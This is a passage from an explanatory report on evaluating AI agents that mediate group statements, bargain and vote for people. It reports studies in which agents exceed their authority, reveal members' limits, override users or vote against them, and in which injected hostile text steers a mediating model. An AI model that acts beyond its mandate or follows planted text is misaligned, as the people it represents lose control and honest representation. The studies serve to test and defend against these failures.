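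In a 2026 discussion paper (*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*), Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest that with a thousand participants, maximising endorsement might produce "short, bland statements", and nobody could easily check whether the system had invented some of the opinions. The vote predictor may also be less accurate for people who don't write in standard English. One remedy would be to show participants their predicted rankings and let them correct them.

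The paper also proposes working in tiers. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would write a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, then for everyone. People could inspect the text at every tier. But if every tier followed its majority, 216 residents could determine the final text, provided they held six seats at each of six tables in each of six clusters. The machine gives minorities some weight, which should reduce this distortion, but a tester would need to shuffle people between tables and see whether the final statement changes.

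### Several statements instead of one

A divided group may be better served by a few clear statements than by one that hides the division. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, designed a process that produces a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict one another. It relies on two kinds of query to a language model:

- **Discriminative query:** how highly would this member rate this statement?
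- **Generative query:** which statement would make the *r*-th highest rating in this set of members as high as possible?

With *n* members and *k* statements, each statement stands for *n*/*k* members. The process works as follows:

1. Ask for the statement that *n*/*k* of the remaining members would rate as highly as possible.
2. Add it to the slate.
3. Assign it to the *n*/*k* members who rate it highest, and set them aside.
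4. Repeat with the remaining members until the slate has *k* statements.

If the model answers every query perfectly, the slate satisfies a form of proportionality called balanced justified representation. This means that if at least *n*/*k* members would all give some statement a certain rating or higher, at least one of them is assigned a statement they rate at least that highly. The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, including ones nobody has proposed.

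Suppose ten members of the cooperative want a slate of two statements, so each stands for five people. Six members want a full renovation and four want low charges. They would rate three possible statements like this, from 0 to 6:

| Statement | Six renovators | Four savers |
|---|---|---|
| "Renovate fully, even if the charge rises" | 6 | 0 |
| "Patch the roof and keep the charge low" | 0 | 6 |
| "We want a well-kept building at a fair cost" | 3 | 3 |

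The fifth-highest rating is 6 for the renovation statement, 0 for the low-charge statement and 3 for the vague one. The process picks the renovation statement and sets aside five of its six supporters, leaving one renovator and the four savers. The vague statement is the only one that all five rate above 0, so the process picks it second.

The savers' own view is missing because there are only four of them and the guarantee requires five. A slate with the renovation and low-charge statements would also satisfy the guarantee, and nine of the ten members would get a statement they rate 6. The guarantee excludes some bad slates, such as one that pairs the low-charge statement with the vague one, but it doesn't identify the best slate.

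Real models answer the queries imperfectly. Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 Americans' views about abortion policy. Given a person's written answers and ratings of four statements, the model predicted their rating of a fifth with an average error of 0.93 on a seven-point scale. When two people had rated the same statement differently, the model correctly predicted who had rated it higher 83.3% of the time, so its predictions reflected more than the statements' overall popularity. It did poorly at finding like-minded groups, and the researchers used a clustering program for that task.

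They then asked a fresh sample of 100 Americans to rate the five statements on the finished slate, and matched each statement to 20 people. Eighty-four said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two ratings. Using new people was a good test of whether the slate represented people beyond its original contributors. But views on abortion fall into familiar camps, so the figure is most informative when compared with a baseline, such as the ratings for five statements that a model writes without reading anyone's opinions.

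Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on total words. A group with 40% of the members controls 40% of the words, so under a 100-word limit the four savers could claim a statement of up to 40 words.

The sequel also shows how errors weaken the guarantee. If predicted ratings can be wrong by β points and generated statements can fall short by δ points, members may end up with a statement 2β + δ points worse than one they could have had. With errors of one point each, that gap can reach three points. In the cooperative, the process could then give all six renovators the vague statement, which they rate 3, instead of the one they rate 6. Boehmer and colleagues proved that no process using such error-prone ratings can guarantee a smaller gap.

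The researchers tested their system on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on suggestions from 41 participants in a public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. GPT-4o both ran the system and, with different instructions, judged how well each slate represented each person. The system had the highest average score in all four cases, between 3.39 and 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 6. On reviews of an obesity drug, however, a slate that GPT-4o wrote without reading any reviews, knowing only the topic and the word limit, scored 3.15, against 3.39 for the full system. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

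### Party statements built from lawmakers' records

A statement can get a high average rating and still ignore a faction. In a 2026 thesis, Gudiño-Rosero measured how well party statements covered such factions in six Swiss parties. Gudiño-Rosero built agents for 138 lawmakers from their speeches, votes and other parliamentary records between 2003 and 2023. For each proposal, the agents stated positions that followed the lawmakers' recorded votes. In each of five rounds, a mediating model drafted party statements, and the agents rated and criticised them.

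To measure coverage, the study grouped lawmakers into factions by how they had voted. A statement covers a faction if the faction's agents rate it at least 3.75 out of 5 on average, and its coverage is the share of factions it covers. Suppose a party has factions of five, four, two and two lawmakers, and a statement covers only the two largest. Its coverage is 50%, although those factions contain nine of the 13 lawmakers.

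The study compared the generated statements with the parties' own press releases on 12 proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. The generated statements had clearly higher coverage in 47 of the 62 available comparisons. This happened most often for parties of the left and centre and least often for the small Evangelical People's Party, in three of seven comparisons.

Agents rated all of these statements, and no lawmaker did. The same agents had supplied the feedback that shaped the statements, which gave the generated statements an advantage over the press releases. To check the agents, Gudiño-Rosero compared their ratings of press releases with ratings based on the same lawmakers' later speeches. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.25 for The Centre, for which the generated statements had seemed to win nine times out of ten. When ratings were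 based on the speeches instead of the older records, the generated statements' wins for the liberal FDP fell from nine out of ten to three out of seven.

Statements with higher coverage can also be less detailed. In its press release against a proposed climate fund, the Centre warned that the fund could cost up to 9.5 billion francs a year. The generated statement included more concerns, such as pressure on the cantons and on households, but gave no figures. Gudiño-Rosero adds that combining every faction's concerns into one statement can hide disagreements that voters would want to know about.

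### Text written to steer the result

A participant can also submit text meant to manipulate the model instead of stating an opinion. Gudiño-Rosero tested this by replacing one person's opinion from the British experiments with hostile text. Groups with no clear majority were the most vulnerable. When the hostile text pushed for agreement, 79% of the previously ambiguous statements changed to agreement.

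The defences removed suspicious text, converted the remaining opinions into structured summaries, and trained the model to count the positions before writing. On one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, they cut the share of statements that changed position from 57.9% to 20.2%. The drawback was that, with the defences in place, about 15% of statements changed position even when nobody had attacked the system.

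Used alone, the filter caught over 99% of the hostile texts, but the share of changed statements fell only to 47.7%, so text that slipped through can't explain most of the remaining changes. The model was probably bad at working out what the majority thought even without hostile text, which would explain why training it to count made the largest difference. A cooperative that gets a strange result should test its system on honest opinions before blaming sabotage.

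### Endorsement, coverage and traceability

Endorsement and coverage depend on how people, or models standing in for them, react to the finished text. Traceability links the text back to what members wrote. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026), Beth Simone Noveck argues that AI summaries of public input should be traceable to the underlying evidence and open to challenge by the people they represent. A tester could calculate the share of a statement's claims that have a source in a member's text. If four of five claims have one, the score is 80%, and the AI may have invented the fifth.

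| Measure | What the tester counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Members' ratings of the statement | Vague wording, and views that the process itself changed |
| Coverage | Factions whose average rating passes a threshold | The size of each faction, and disagreement inside it |
| Traceability | Claims with a source in members' texts | Points the statement left out, and how many members held each view |

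These measures can easily favour a statement that decides nothing, as the ten members' ratings show. The renovation statement has an average rating of 3.6 and the vague one 3.0. If a faction counts as covered at a rating of 3 or more, the vague statement covers both factions and the renovation statement covers only one. If the threshold is 4, the vague statement covers neither. Both statements could be fully traceable, since every member presumably wrote something about upkeep or cost.

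Besides tracing the statement's points back to members, a test of traceability needs to count how many of the members' main points reached the statement. Traceability can also conflict with protection against hostile text. If the model sees only structured summaries, it no longer works from members' own words, so the system would have to keep the originals and link each summary to them.

None of the three measures directly tests whether members who endorse a statement agree on what to do. The board could test this by asking each member who endorses the statement which of plans A, B and C they support. If those who want the cheapest plan answer A and those who want the new heating system answer C, they still disagree about which plan to choose, even though they endorsed the same statement.

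## Bargaining experiments: good deals, bad deals and who notices

Members who endorse the same statement but want different plans could let their agents bargain over which plan to choose. A bargain is harder to check than a vote. A tester can compare an agent's ballot with its member's own, but no member can write down the right deal in advance, because it depends on what the other side will accept.

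### What makes a deal good

To judge a deal, a tester needs to know what the member would have without it. A member's reservation value is the value of the worst deal she would accept over no deal. Her surplus is the value of the actual deal minus her reservation value. The tester also needs to know how much each issue matters to her, because most bargains involve conceding on one issue to gain on another.

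Suppose two members of the cooperative bargain over the renovation. The top-floor member wants the roof done first and the work done in summer, while the ground-floor member wants the windows done first and the work done in autumn. The top-floor member values getting her preferred order at 8 points and her preferred season at 2. For the ground-floor member, the order is worth 3 points and the season 7. If they reach no deal, the board postpones the work, which each of them values at 1 point.

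| Deal | Top-floor surplus | Ground-floor surplus | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof first, in autumn | 7 | 6 | 42 |
| Halfway on both issues | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Windows first, in summer | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A deal is Pareto efficient if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Meeting halfway isn't efficient, because both members would prefer doing the roof first in autumn. But an efficient deal isn't always acceptable to both sides. Doing the roof first in summer is efficient because it gives the top-floor member everything she wants, but the ground-floor member would rather have no deal.

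The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is the deal with the largest product of surpluses. Here that is the roof first in autumn. Doubling all of one member's points would double every product and leave the choice unchanged, so a tester doesn't have to compare one person's points with another's, which Arrow thought made no sense. But the solution favours members who can easily walk away, which some people would consider unfair.

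Now suppose the top-floor member's agent knows that she wants the roof first and the work in summer, but not how much each matters to her. "Roof first, in autumn" and "windows first, in summer" each give her one of the two things she wants, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them. If it accepts windows first in summer, she gets a surplus of 1 when she could have had 7, and the ground-floor member also loses out. Yet this agent would get a perfect score on held-out ballots with a separate question for each issue.

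### Project Deal: the same goods in four markets

Anthropic ran Project Deal, the office market in which agents traded employees' belongings, as four parallel markets with the same people and goods. It gave each of the 69 employees a budget of $100 and published the results in April 2026. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Participants learned which market was real only after completing a survey. The real market was one of the two all-Opus markets, and its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000 in total.

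A seller's surplus is the price minus her reservation value, which is hard to observe. But when the same item is sold in several markets, her reservation value is presumably the same in each, so a difference in price is also a difference in surplus. An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 in one market, and a Haiku agent sold the same ruby for $35 in another. The seller was therefore $30 better off with Opus, whatever the ruby was worth to her.

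On average, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did, and paid $2.45 less as buyers. Each effect was 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. People also completed about two more deals when Opus represented them. The price effects come only from completed deals, so they may overstate the advantage if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

Members' instructions seemed to matter less than the model. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After accounting for the higher asking prices, Anthropic found no significant effect of the instructions on sale prices. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining did not pay less either. These results give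 no evidence that a member could make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions.

### Losses that people did not notice

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction was about 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, a difference chance could easily explain.

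An average near 4 could come from deals that seemed unfair, because one deal rated 2 and another rated 6 also average 4. Participants' rankings of their overall results are more informative. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 35% of the time.

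Some participants may have been able to tell the difference. With 28 people, the result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred the same model. Even if 65% of people in general would prefer their Opus results, a sample of 28 would reach that threshold less than a third of the time. The losses were also small. The average participant made about five deals in the real market, so losing $2.50 on each would cost about $13. An employee could reasonably care more about which things they ended up with.

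Even so, a test based on satisfaction would have rated the two models about equally, although one got clearly worse terms. Most people would also find the difference harder to notice than these participants did, because the survey showed participants their results from all four markets. A member of the cooperative would see only one deal and could not know what another agent would have obtained. The top-floor member in the earlier example might be pleased with her surplus of 1, since it is better than a postponed renovation.

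The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and they were trading with colleagues. Of these, 46% said they would pay for such a service, which is weak evidence of how the public would feel. The price effects are more reliable, because Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed markets, but their size might differ among strangers with more at stake.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) looked more closely at what agents knew about the people they represented. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude about their reading for about five minutes, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books, and the agents ordered 61% of pairs of these books the same way their people did, against 50% by chance. The agents traded well with the information they had, and the market fell short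 mostly because they knew too little about the participants. Bargaining skill can't make up for this, because an agent that gets 39% of pairs wrong will sometimes bargain effectively for a book its person doesn't want.

### When researchers assign the values

Researchers can measure surplus exactly if they set the value of the goods being traded. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three. Players held coloured chips with private values and took turns proposing swaps, such as seven red chips for three green ones. The researchers could calculate the largest total gain available to each group, so they scored the group's actual gain as a share of that maximum.

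In each game, the players were offered one kind of help, which they could ignore on any turn. An advisor recommended a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move for the player, who could not veto it. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

Groups without any AI had achieved 53.7% of the maximum in an earlier experiment. The table shows how much each kind of help added, and how many players would choose it for another game:

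| Help available | Gain, in percentage points | p-value, before → after correction | Players who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 0.6 | 0.89 → 1.00 | 44% |
| Coach | 2.6 | 0.51 → 1.00 | 15% |
| Delegate | 8.4 | 0.03 → 0.10 | 19% |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the help had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Testing three kinds of help makes it more likely that at least one will fall below 0.05 by chance, so Zhu and colleagues applied a correction that triples the smallest p-value. After the correction, the delegate's gain was no longer significant. The result is promising but needs another experiment. The evidence that players preferred the advisor is much stronger.

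The design also leaves other explanations open. The groups without AI came from the earlier experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to play without help. The model also took about 10 seconds of a 60-second turn to respond, which left players less time to consider advice from an advisor or a coach, whereas a delegate made the move for them.

Zhu and colleagues think the delegate did best because people weaken an agent's proposals when they can edit or ignore them. Among players who asked the advisor for a proposal, 29% changed it before submitting it. But the AI-assisted proposals that other players accepted created almost as much value with an advisor (3.20 per trade) as with a delegate (3.29). The difference was larger for proposals people made without help, which created 2.68 when an advisor was available and 3.11 when a delegate was. The delegates' offers may have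 encouraged everyone to make better ones, but the researchers acknowledge that skilled bargainers may have chosen to play for themselves.

It is also unclear whether editing a proposal was always a mistake. People in this game tend to favour cautious, even swaps, such as one chip for one chip. Some may have cared about treating others fairly, which the score doesn't measure because it counts only the value of the chips. A delegate could then raise its player's score by disregarding something the player wanted. Also, because the values were assigned, nobody had to find out what the players preferred, which is the hardest part of representing someone.

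### Measuring agents against an equilibrium

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compares agents' bargaining with the predictions of economic theory, without human participants. A buyer and a seller bargain over a contract that sets a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is its best response to the other's given its beliefs, and each side updates those beliefs logically as offers arrive.

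The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the largest possible surplus. They took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. The agents were told that each extra round made the deal worth less. After accounting for that loss, they captured 66.2% of the surplus, compared with 96.4% in the equilibrium. The loss may not be real for a cooperative, because a round between agents takes seconds.

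These averages don't show that some contracts lost money for one side. The agents had instructions to reject such contracts, but the weakest model from each company agreed to them in 19.2% of negotiations on average. The rate was 0.6% for the middle models and zero for the strongest.

A buyer's agent can easily agree to a loss by treating average demand as guaranteed sales. In this game, each unit sells for 60. When demand is low, it averages 40 units but varies, so a buyer who orders 40 can expect to sell only about 36, for about 2,160. An agent that assumes all 40 will sell would expect 2,400, so it might agree to pay 2,300 and lose about 140 on average. In 79% of the loss-making contracts, the buyer's payment was higher than its expected revenue. A simple program can catch this error by calculating each side's expected profit before the contract becomes binding. A cooperative could run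 the same check on its members' deals, but only if it had recorded their reservation values.

How the two sides divided the surplus depended on which company made the model. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen3-Max, took 91% as a buyer, but because it was also the seller, this could equally be due to strong buying or weak selling. When Qwen3-Max sold to the other companies' strongest models, it kept only 27% of the surplus.

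This qualifies the lesson of Project Deal, which compared two models from the same company. Liang and Xu also found that OpenAI's stronger model got a larger share than its weaker one in either role, but between companies, a model's general ability did not reliably predict which model would get more. Two members with identical preferences could therefore get different deals because their agents came from different companies, and paying for a more capable model might not close the gap.

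The agents also pulled the division towards the middle. When the buyer was under much more time pressure than the seller, the buyer got 40% of the surplus, compared with about 13% in equilibrium. With the pressure reversed, the buyer got 71%, compared with 91% in equilibrium. Both results are errors if the equilibrium is the standard, but a member who values even splits might disagree. An equilibrium describes what skilled, self-interested bargainers would do, which is not necessarily fair or what the members want.

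### Duties that surplus leaves out

An agent can also get its member a profitable deal by means the member never allowed. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, built a test called SovereignNegotiation-Bench around five duties that human agents have in law:

- **Loyalty:** never accept terms worse than the member's limit.
- **Obedience:** ask before going beyond the authority the member has given.
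- **Confidentiality:** keep the member's limit, weaknesses and sensitive facts private.
- **Candour:** make no false claims.
- **Diligence:** pursue the remedies available, such as taking a complaint to a higher level.

The test has 1,764 scenarios, such as disputing a bill or selling a bicycle. A program plays the member, who can approve or refuse requests and sometimes changes the limit partway through. Another program plays the other side, which may bluff, invent deadlines or hide instructions to the agent in its messages. To measure how good a deal is, Liu calculates:

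Normalised surplus = (value of the deal − member's limit) / (best achievable value − member's limit)

In one scenario, an agent sought a credit on an internet bill for a member who would accept no less than $145. The company had offered $140. The agent asked for $165 but added that its client needed at least $145, and the company settled at $145. The agent respected the member's limit but lost all its bargaining power by revealing it. The settlement scored zero, whereas a credit of $165 would have scored 0.5 if a careful agent could have obtained $185.

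Sixteen of the 17 models revealed their member's limit more often than they broke it. When Liu had a simple rule-based agent state its limit in one added sentence, its average score fell from 0.70 to zero. The same kind of sentence lowered two language models' scores by about 0.3 in cases where they had otherwise kept the limit secret and still reached a deal. The size of these losses depends on the experiment's design, because the other side always exploited a revealed limit fully, and real bargainers may not.

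Across all the models, 48% of agreements involved a breach of loyalty, obedience or confidentiality. In 29% of those agreements, the member still got a positive surplus, so a test that checked only whether the deal was profitable would have passed them. An agent commits such a breach if, for example, it accepts an offer that the member had asked to approve first. In a cooperative, an agent might agree to a higher charge that its member can afford but had wanted to decide on herself.

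The best model reached the correct outcome without any of these three breaches in 75% of scenarios, and the worst in 6%. The careful rule-based agent did so in 92%, so most scenarios were solvable. Liu tested only openly available models, with their step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low, so the leading models might do much better. The breach figures come from automatic detectors that nobody had checked by hand.

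For one model, Liu added a program to block agreements the member had not authorised. It prevented nearly all of them, but the agent still revealed secrets because the program did not check the agent's messages. Adding a checklist of duties to the agent's instructions did not significantly change its overall success.

### Trading votes for tokens

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated users who had to share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about them. A cooperative should therefore compare the two arrangements before assuming that personal agents will represent its members better.

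In the Stanford class's simulated legislature, described in *Training AI to Govern for Us*, each agent had 100 tokens to trade for votes on the three proposals that had divided the students most. Once an agent accepted a deal, the software enforced it, whatever the agent later said it wanted to do.

Many agents paid others that were already voting their way. Suppose 14 agents plan to vote yes and 16 plan to vote no. A supporter has to win over two opponents to pass the proposal by 16 to 14, and paying other supporters leaves the count unchanged. Such payments could still protect a vote, because a binding deal stops a rival from buying it, but the class's organisers saw no sign that the agents were reasoning this way. The agents may not have understood which votes they needed to buy.

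Some agents also voted against their own members' positions. In a legislature with vote trading, this can benefit a member who gives up a minor vote to win a major one. One student's agent sold its vote on the proposal he cared about least, then spent the tokens on the other two. He thought this trade matched his preferences better than anything else the agent did. A fidelity score would have counted the sold vote as an error, as it would a tactical ballot.

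Trading does not seem to explain the agent that opposed its student on every proposal, because it had failed to persuade anyone to make a deal. Its student could find no clear reason for its votes in its reasoning log. Telling a useful concession from a betrayal requires knowing how much each proposal matters to the member, and almost none of the students had built this into their agents. The tokens were also worth nothing outside the game, so there was no real surplus to measure.

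A single classroom run can show that these failures are possible with these agents and rules, but not how common they are or what causes them. The thirty agents reacted to one another's offers, so they count as one observation of a legislature rather than thirty independent ones. If something happens in the only run, the 95% confidence interval for its true frequency is about 3% to 100% of runs. If it happened in ten of twenty runs with the same settings, the interval would narrow to 27% to 73%.

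The organisers want about twenty more runs, varying features such as the number of tokens and proposals. The most useful comparison would be runs in which the same agents vote on the same proposals without tokens. If agents reversed their members' positions just as often in those runs, vote trading would not be the cause.

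## Records of systems in use

The Stanford legislature ran once, in a classroom, but platforms and companies that use agents for months produce records of what the agents did, whether members corrected them, and the results of the votes. Most of these records don't include the members' own answers to the same questions, so they allow only indirect checks.

### Agents that act while members are away

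By May 2026, the public platform Habermolt had hosted 140 debates, and its 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues published the agents' instructions. An agent learns about its user through casual chat, asking one question at a time and saving anything meaningful in its memory.

An agent can enter a debate in two ways. The user can send it to a particular debate, which starts a detailed interview on the topic. The agent can also act alone, in debates the user may not know exist. On a schedule the user sets, it looks through the open debates and joins those for which it judges that it has enough information about the user. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences, ranks the competing statements, and may add a statement of its own after reading everyone's opinions. The platform recounts the rankings after every edit.

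Some of the instructions could distort a user's view. The agent has to open an opinion with a clear claim and avoid hedges such as "however". When ranking statements, it has to put vague ones low, whether or not its user minds vagueness. As a useful safeguard, the agent is also instructed to say that it has no clear position if the memory gives no clear signal.

Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those they wrote after a topic interview, as the earlier similarity scores showed. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written without the user began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, produced opinions just as similar. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive either.

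This is only indirect evidence that the agents misrepresented anyone, because the users may have agreed with one another. Those who asked for an interview also chose the debate, so they may have had more distinctive views on it. The comparison includes only 33 opinions from interviews. Similarity also depends on wording, and two texts with the same opening can reach opposite conclusions. Varied opinions are not necessarily accurate either. If the platform had shuffled the opinions in each debate among its users, the similarity would be the same, but many users would have someone else's opinion. A more direct test would have an agent write an opinion from its memory of a user, interview that user, write another, and ask the user which was closer to their view.

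### Why silence is not consent

Habermolt users can edit everything their agents produce, including the memory, opinions and rankings. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform, only eight had revised one.

The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked. If every revision corrects a misrepresentation, the share of users who revise equals the share who were misrepresented multiplied by the fraction of those users who noticed and acted. A revision rate of 9% could mean that agents misrepresented 9% of users and all of them responded, or that agents misrepresented 90% and one in ten responded. The share misrepresented could also be below 9%, because some people revise an opinion after changing their minds, and the platform doesn't record the reason.

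Low and Duys think people don't check an agent when the debate won't affect anything they care about. Users might check more often if the result determined their monthly charge. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that some would still miss errors.

Habermolt sends users a weekly email about something their agent did, to bring them back. A language model chooses the action most likely to misrepresent the user, using the agent's stored memory. If that memory is wrong and the agent's opinion matches it, the model will rate the risk as low. Emails about randomly chosen opinions would give a better estimate of the error rate if most people answered them.

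Users explained only a few of their corrections. Low and colleagues examined 15 such critiques, about half of them prompted by an email about actions that seemed especially risky. Some users softened claims that were too strong, for example by changing "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure. The instruction against hedging may have contributed to the overstatement. Other users added considerations that the agent had left out, and one complained that the text was too hard to understand.

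The agents' rewrites did not always help. When one user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union, the agent conceded the point but still favoured world government, and the user gave up. Successful corrections usually update the agent's memory and so affect its future opinions, but similar opinions in earlier debates stay unchanged unless the user finds and edits each one.

### Ten ways to write a group statement

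Low and colleagues also tested whether Habermolt's process produces good group statements. They wanted statements to be representative, meaning that participants would recognise them as their own, and actionable, meaning that a policymaker could draft a rule from them. They compared ten methods on the same ten debates:

- In three methods, one language model read all the opinions and wrote a statement. The basic version asked for a position most people would endorse, another asked for specific details, and the third looked for a strongly held position.
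- Two methods used the statements and rankings that Habermolt's agents had already produced. One counted the rankings with the Schulze method and the other with Bradley–Terry, a statistical model that estimates each statement's strength from pairwise comparisons.
- In two methods, one model wrote 15 candidate statements and the agents ranked them.
- In three methods, each agent wrote a statement based on its own user's opinion, and the methods differed in how they chose the winner.

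Two other language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the results. For each participant, a judge read the agent's stored profile and opinion, then chose between a method's statement and the basic single-model statement. It chose again with the two statements in reverse order, and the researchers counted only consistent choices. The judges also rated how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for text that reads like a law.

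| Method | Preferred to the basic statement: GPT / Claude | Actionability: GPT / Claude |
|---|---|---|
| One model, basic version | 50% / 50% (by definition) | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One model, asked to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Habermolt, Schulze | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Habermolt, Bradley–Terry | 57% / 88% | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| One model writes 15 candidates, agents rank them | 24% / 36% | 2.3 / 1.8 |

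Habermolt's own method scored highest for representativeness, while asking for specific details produced the most actionable statements. Low and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Some people will reject a statement that names who must act and by when, but a statement that stays close to what everyone shares tends to become generic. Habermolt's winning statements scored about 2 on actionability, the same level as "AI systems should be transparent and accountable", even though the agents had instructions to rank vague statements low.

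The size of the trade-off depends heavily on the judge. The specific statement scores 36 points lower than Habermolt's on representativeness when GPT is the judge, but only six points lower when Claude is. Many groups would accept a six-point loss for a statement they could act on. Averaging the two judges' scores hides this disagreement, and no users rated the statements to settle it.

Both judges also relied on the agents' profiles, so neither could detect errors in them. Suppose a member of the cooperative complains mainly about the cold, but her agent records only that she is worried about charges. The agent writes an opinion against the renovation and ranks the cheapest statement first. A judge that reads the same profile and opinion will probably conclude that this statement represents her well.

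This may also favour Habermolt's method, because its agents ranked the statements using the same profiles and opinions that the judges read. That can't be the whole explanation, since other methods that used agents' rankings did worse than the basic statement. But the comparison measures how well a statement fits what the agents recorded, which may differ from what the users want.

### Company votes

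When people own shares through a fund, the fund's manager usually casts their votes, a practice called proxy voting. Under the scheme in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, each investor's AI representative would estimate how likely the investor is to support a proposal. The fund would then calculate:

Estimated support = sum of (investor's share of the fund × probability that the investor supports the proposal)

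The fund could use these probabilities as they are or round each one to a yes or no. Suppose one investor owns 60% of a fund and has a 55% chance of supporting a proposal, while another owns 40% and has a 10% chance. Estimated support is 37% without rounding and 60% with it. If the fund casts all its votes with the majority, rounding changes its vote from no to yes. Errors about large investors also affect the estimate more, so a tester would have to weight accuracy by the size of each investment.

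The proposal includes a direct check, comparing the predictions with investors' own votes, collected on existing proposals. It reports no results. Most AI systems now used for company votes have a different aim.

The best-known system is Proxy IQ, which the asset manager J.P. Morgan adopted in place of outside voting advisers. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (2026), it analyses data from more than 3,000 company meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers. J.P. Morgan publishes its voting record and policies. But J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Investment Stewardship* page says the firm votes on its "reasonable judgment" of clients' long-term interests, which makes the firm a trustee. Outsiders can use these records to check whether the votes follow the policies, but not whether clients would have voted the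 same way.

*The AI Proxy Advisor* (2026) uses a different standard, the effect on the share price. Its model predicts how the price would react if a proposal passed or failed, then recommends the option with the better predicted reaction. An investor who would accept a lower return to reduce pollution could get advice that is correct by this standard but contrary to her wishes.

The voting service iconik comes closer to following its clients. Its rules engine votes according to a policy that the investor chooses or writes, and reports the outcomes. In *Meet iconik*, TRFF, a foundation that uses the service, explains that it can review and change votes before iconik casts them. Those changes would be useful evidence of errors, but unchanged votes have the same problem as unrevised opinions on Habermolt.

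AI representatives would have to improve on simpler systems such as Vanguard's Investor Choice, in which investors pick a general voting policy for their share of a fund. Vanguard (2026) reports that participation rose from 82,000 investors to 507,000 in a year, although they held only about 4% of the eligible assets. Weighted by assets, 38% of choices went to a policy of following company boards, 28% to the fund's own policy and 12% to a policy focused on environmental and social issues. Among investors with Vanguard accounts, 38% of those under 30 chose the environmental and social policy, compared with 16% of those aged 62 to 80. Because investors made these choices themselves, a tester could check whether AI representatives reproduce the age difference, but the choices don't show what investors think about any particular proposal.

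The other system, a programme at Goldman Sachs, requires even less of shareholders. Individuals who enrol give a standing instruction to vote with the board at every meeting, though they can change a vote or leave. Hunter (2026) reports in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cleared this programme and a similar one at Tesla in September 2026. Only about 30% of individual investors' shares are normally voted, compared with 77% for institutions, so such programmes could change results. Companies don't have to offer a standing instruction to vote against the board. A shareholder who enrols has agreed to the procedure, but leaving her vote on a particular pay package unchanged doesn't show that she supports it.

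More such arrangements are likely. The SEC confirmed in December 2026 that advisers may let fund investors state their preferences and then cast the fund's votes in proportion to those preferences (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*). If AI representatives supplied the preferences, their errors would directly affect the fund's votes.

### Votes in blockchain organisations

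A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is an online group whose members usually have voting power in proportion to the digital tokens they hold. Software on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, can carry out the result automatically. Turnout is often below 10%, which makes automatic voting attractive.

Some DAOs already let members delegate to an AI agent. The platform DeGov offers each organisation one shared agent, which votes before each deadline. DeGov (2025) tells members they no longer need to monitor proposals after delegating. In a post on another project's forum, *Does IOTA plan to explore Agentic Delegators?*, DeGov lists ENS and Lazy Summer Protocol as live uses. The agent explains its votes with reasons drawn from the proposal, members' comments and poll results.

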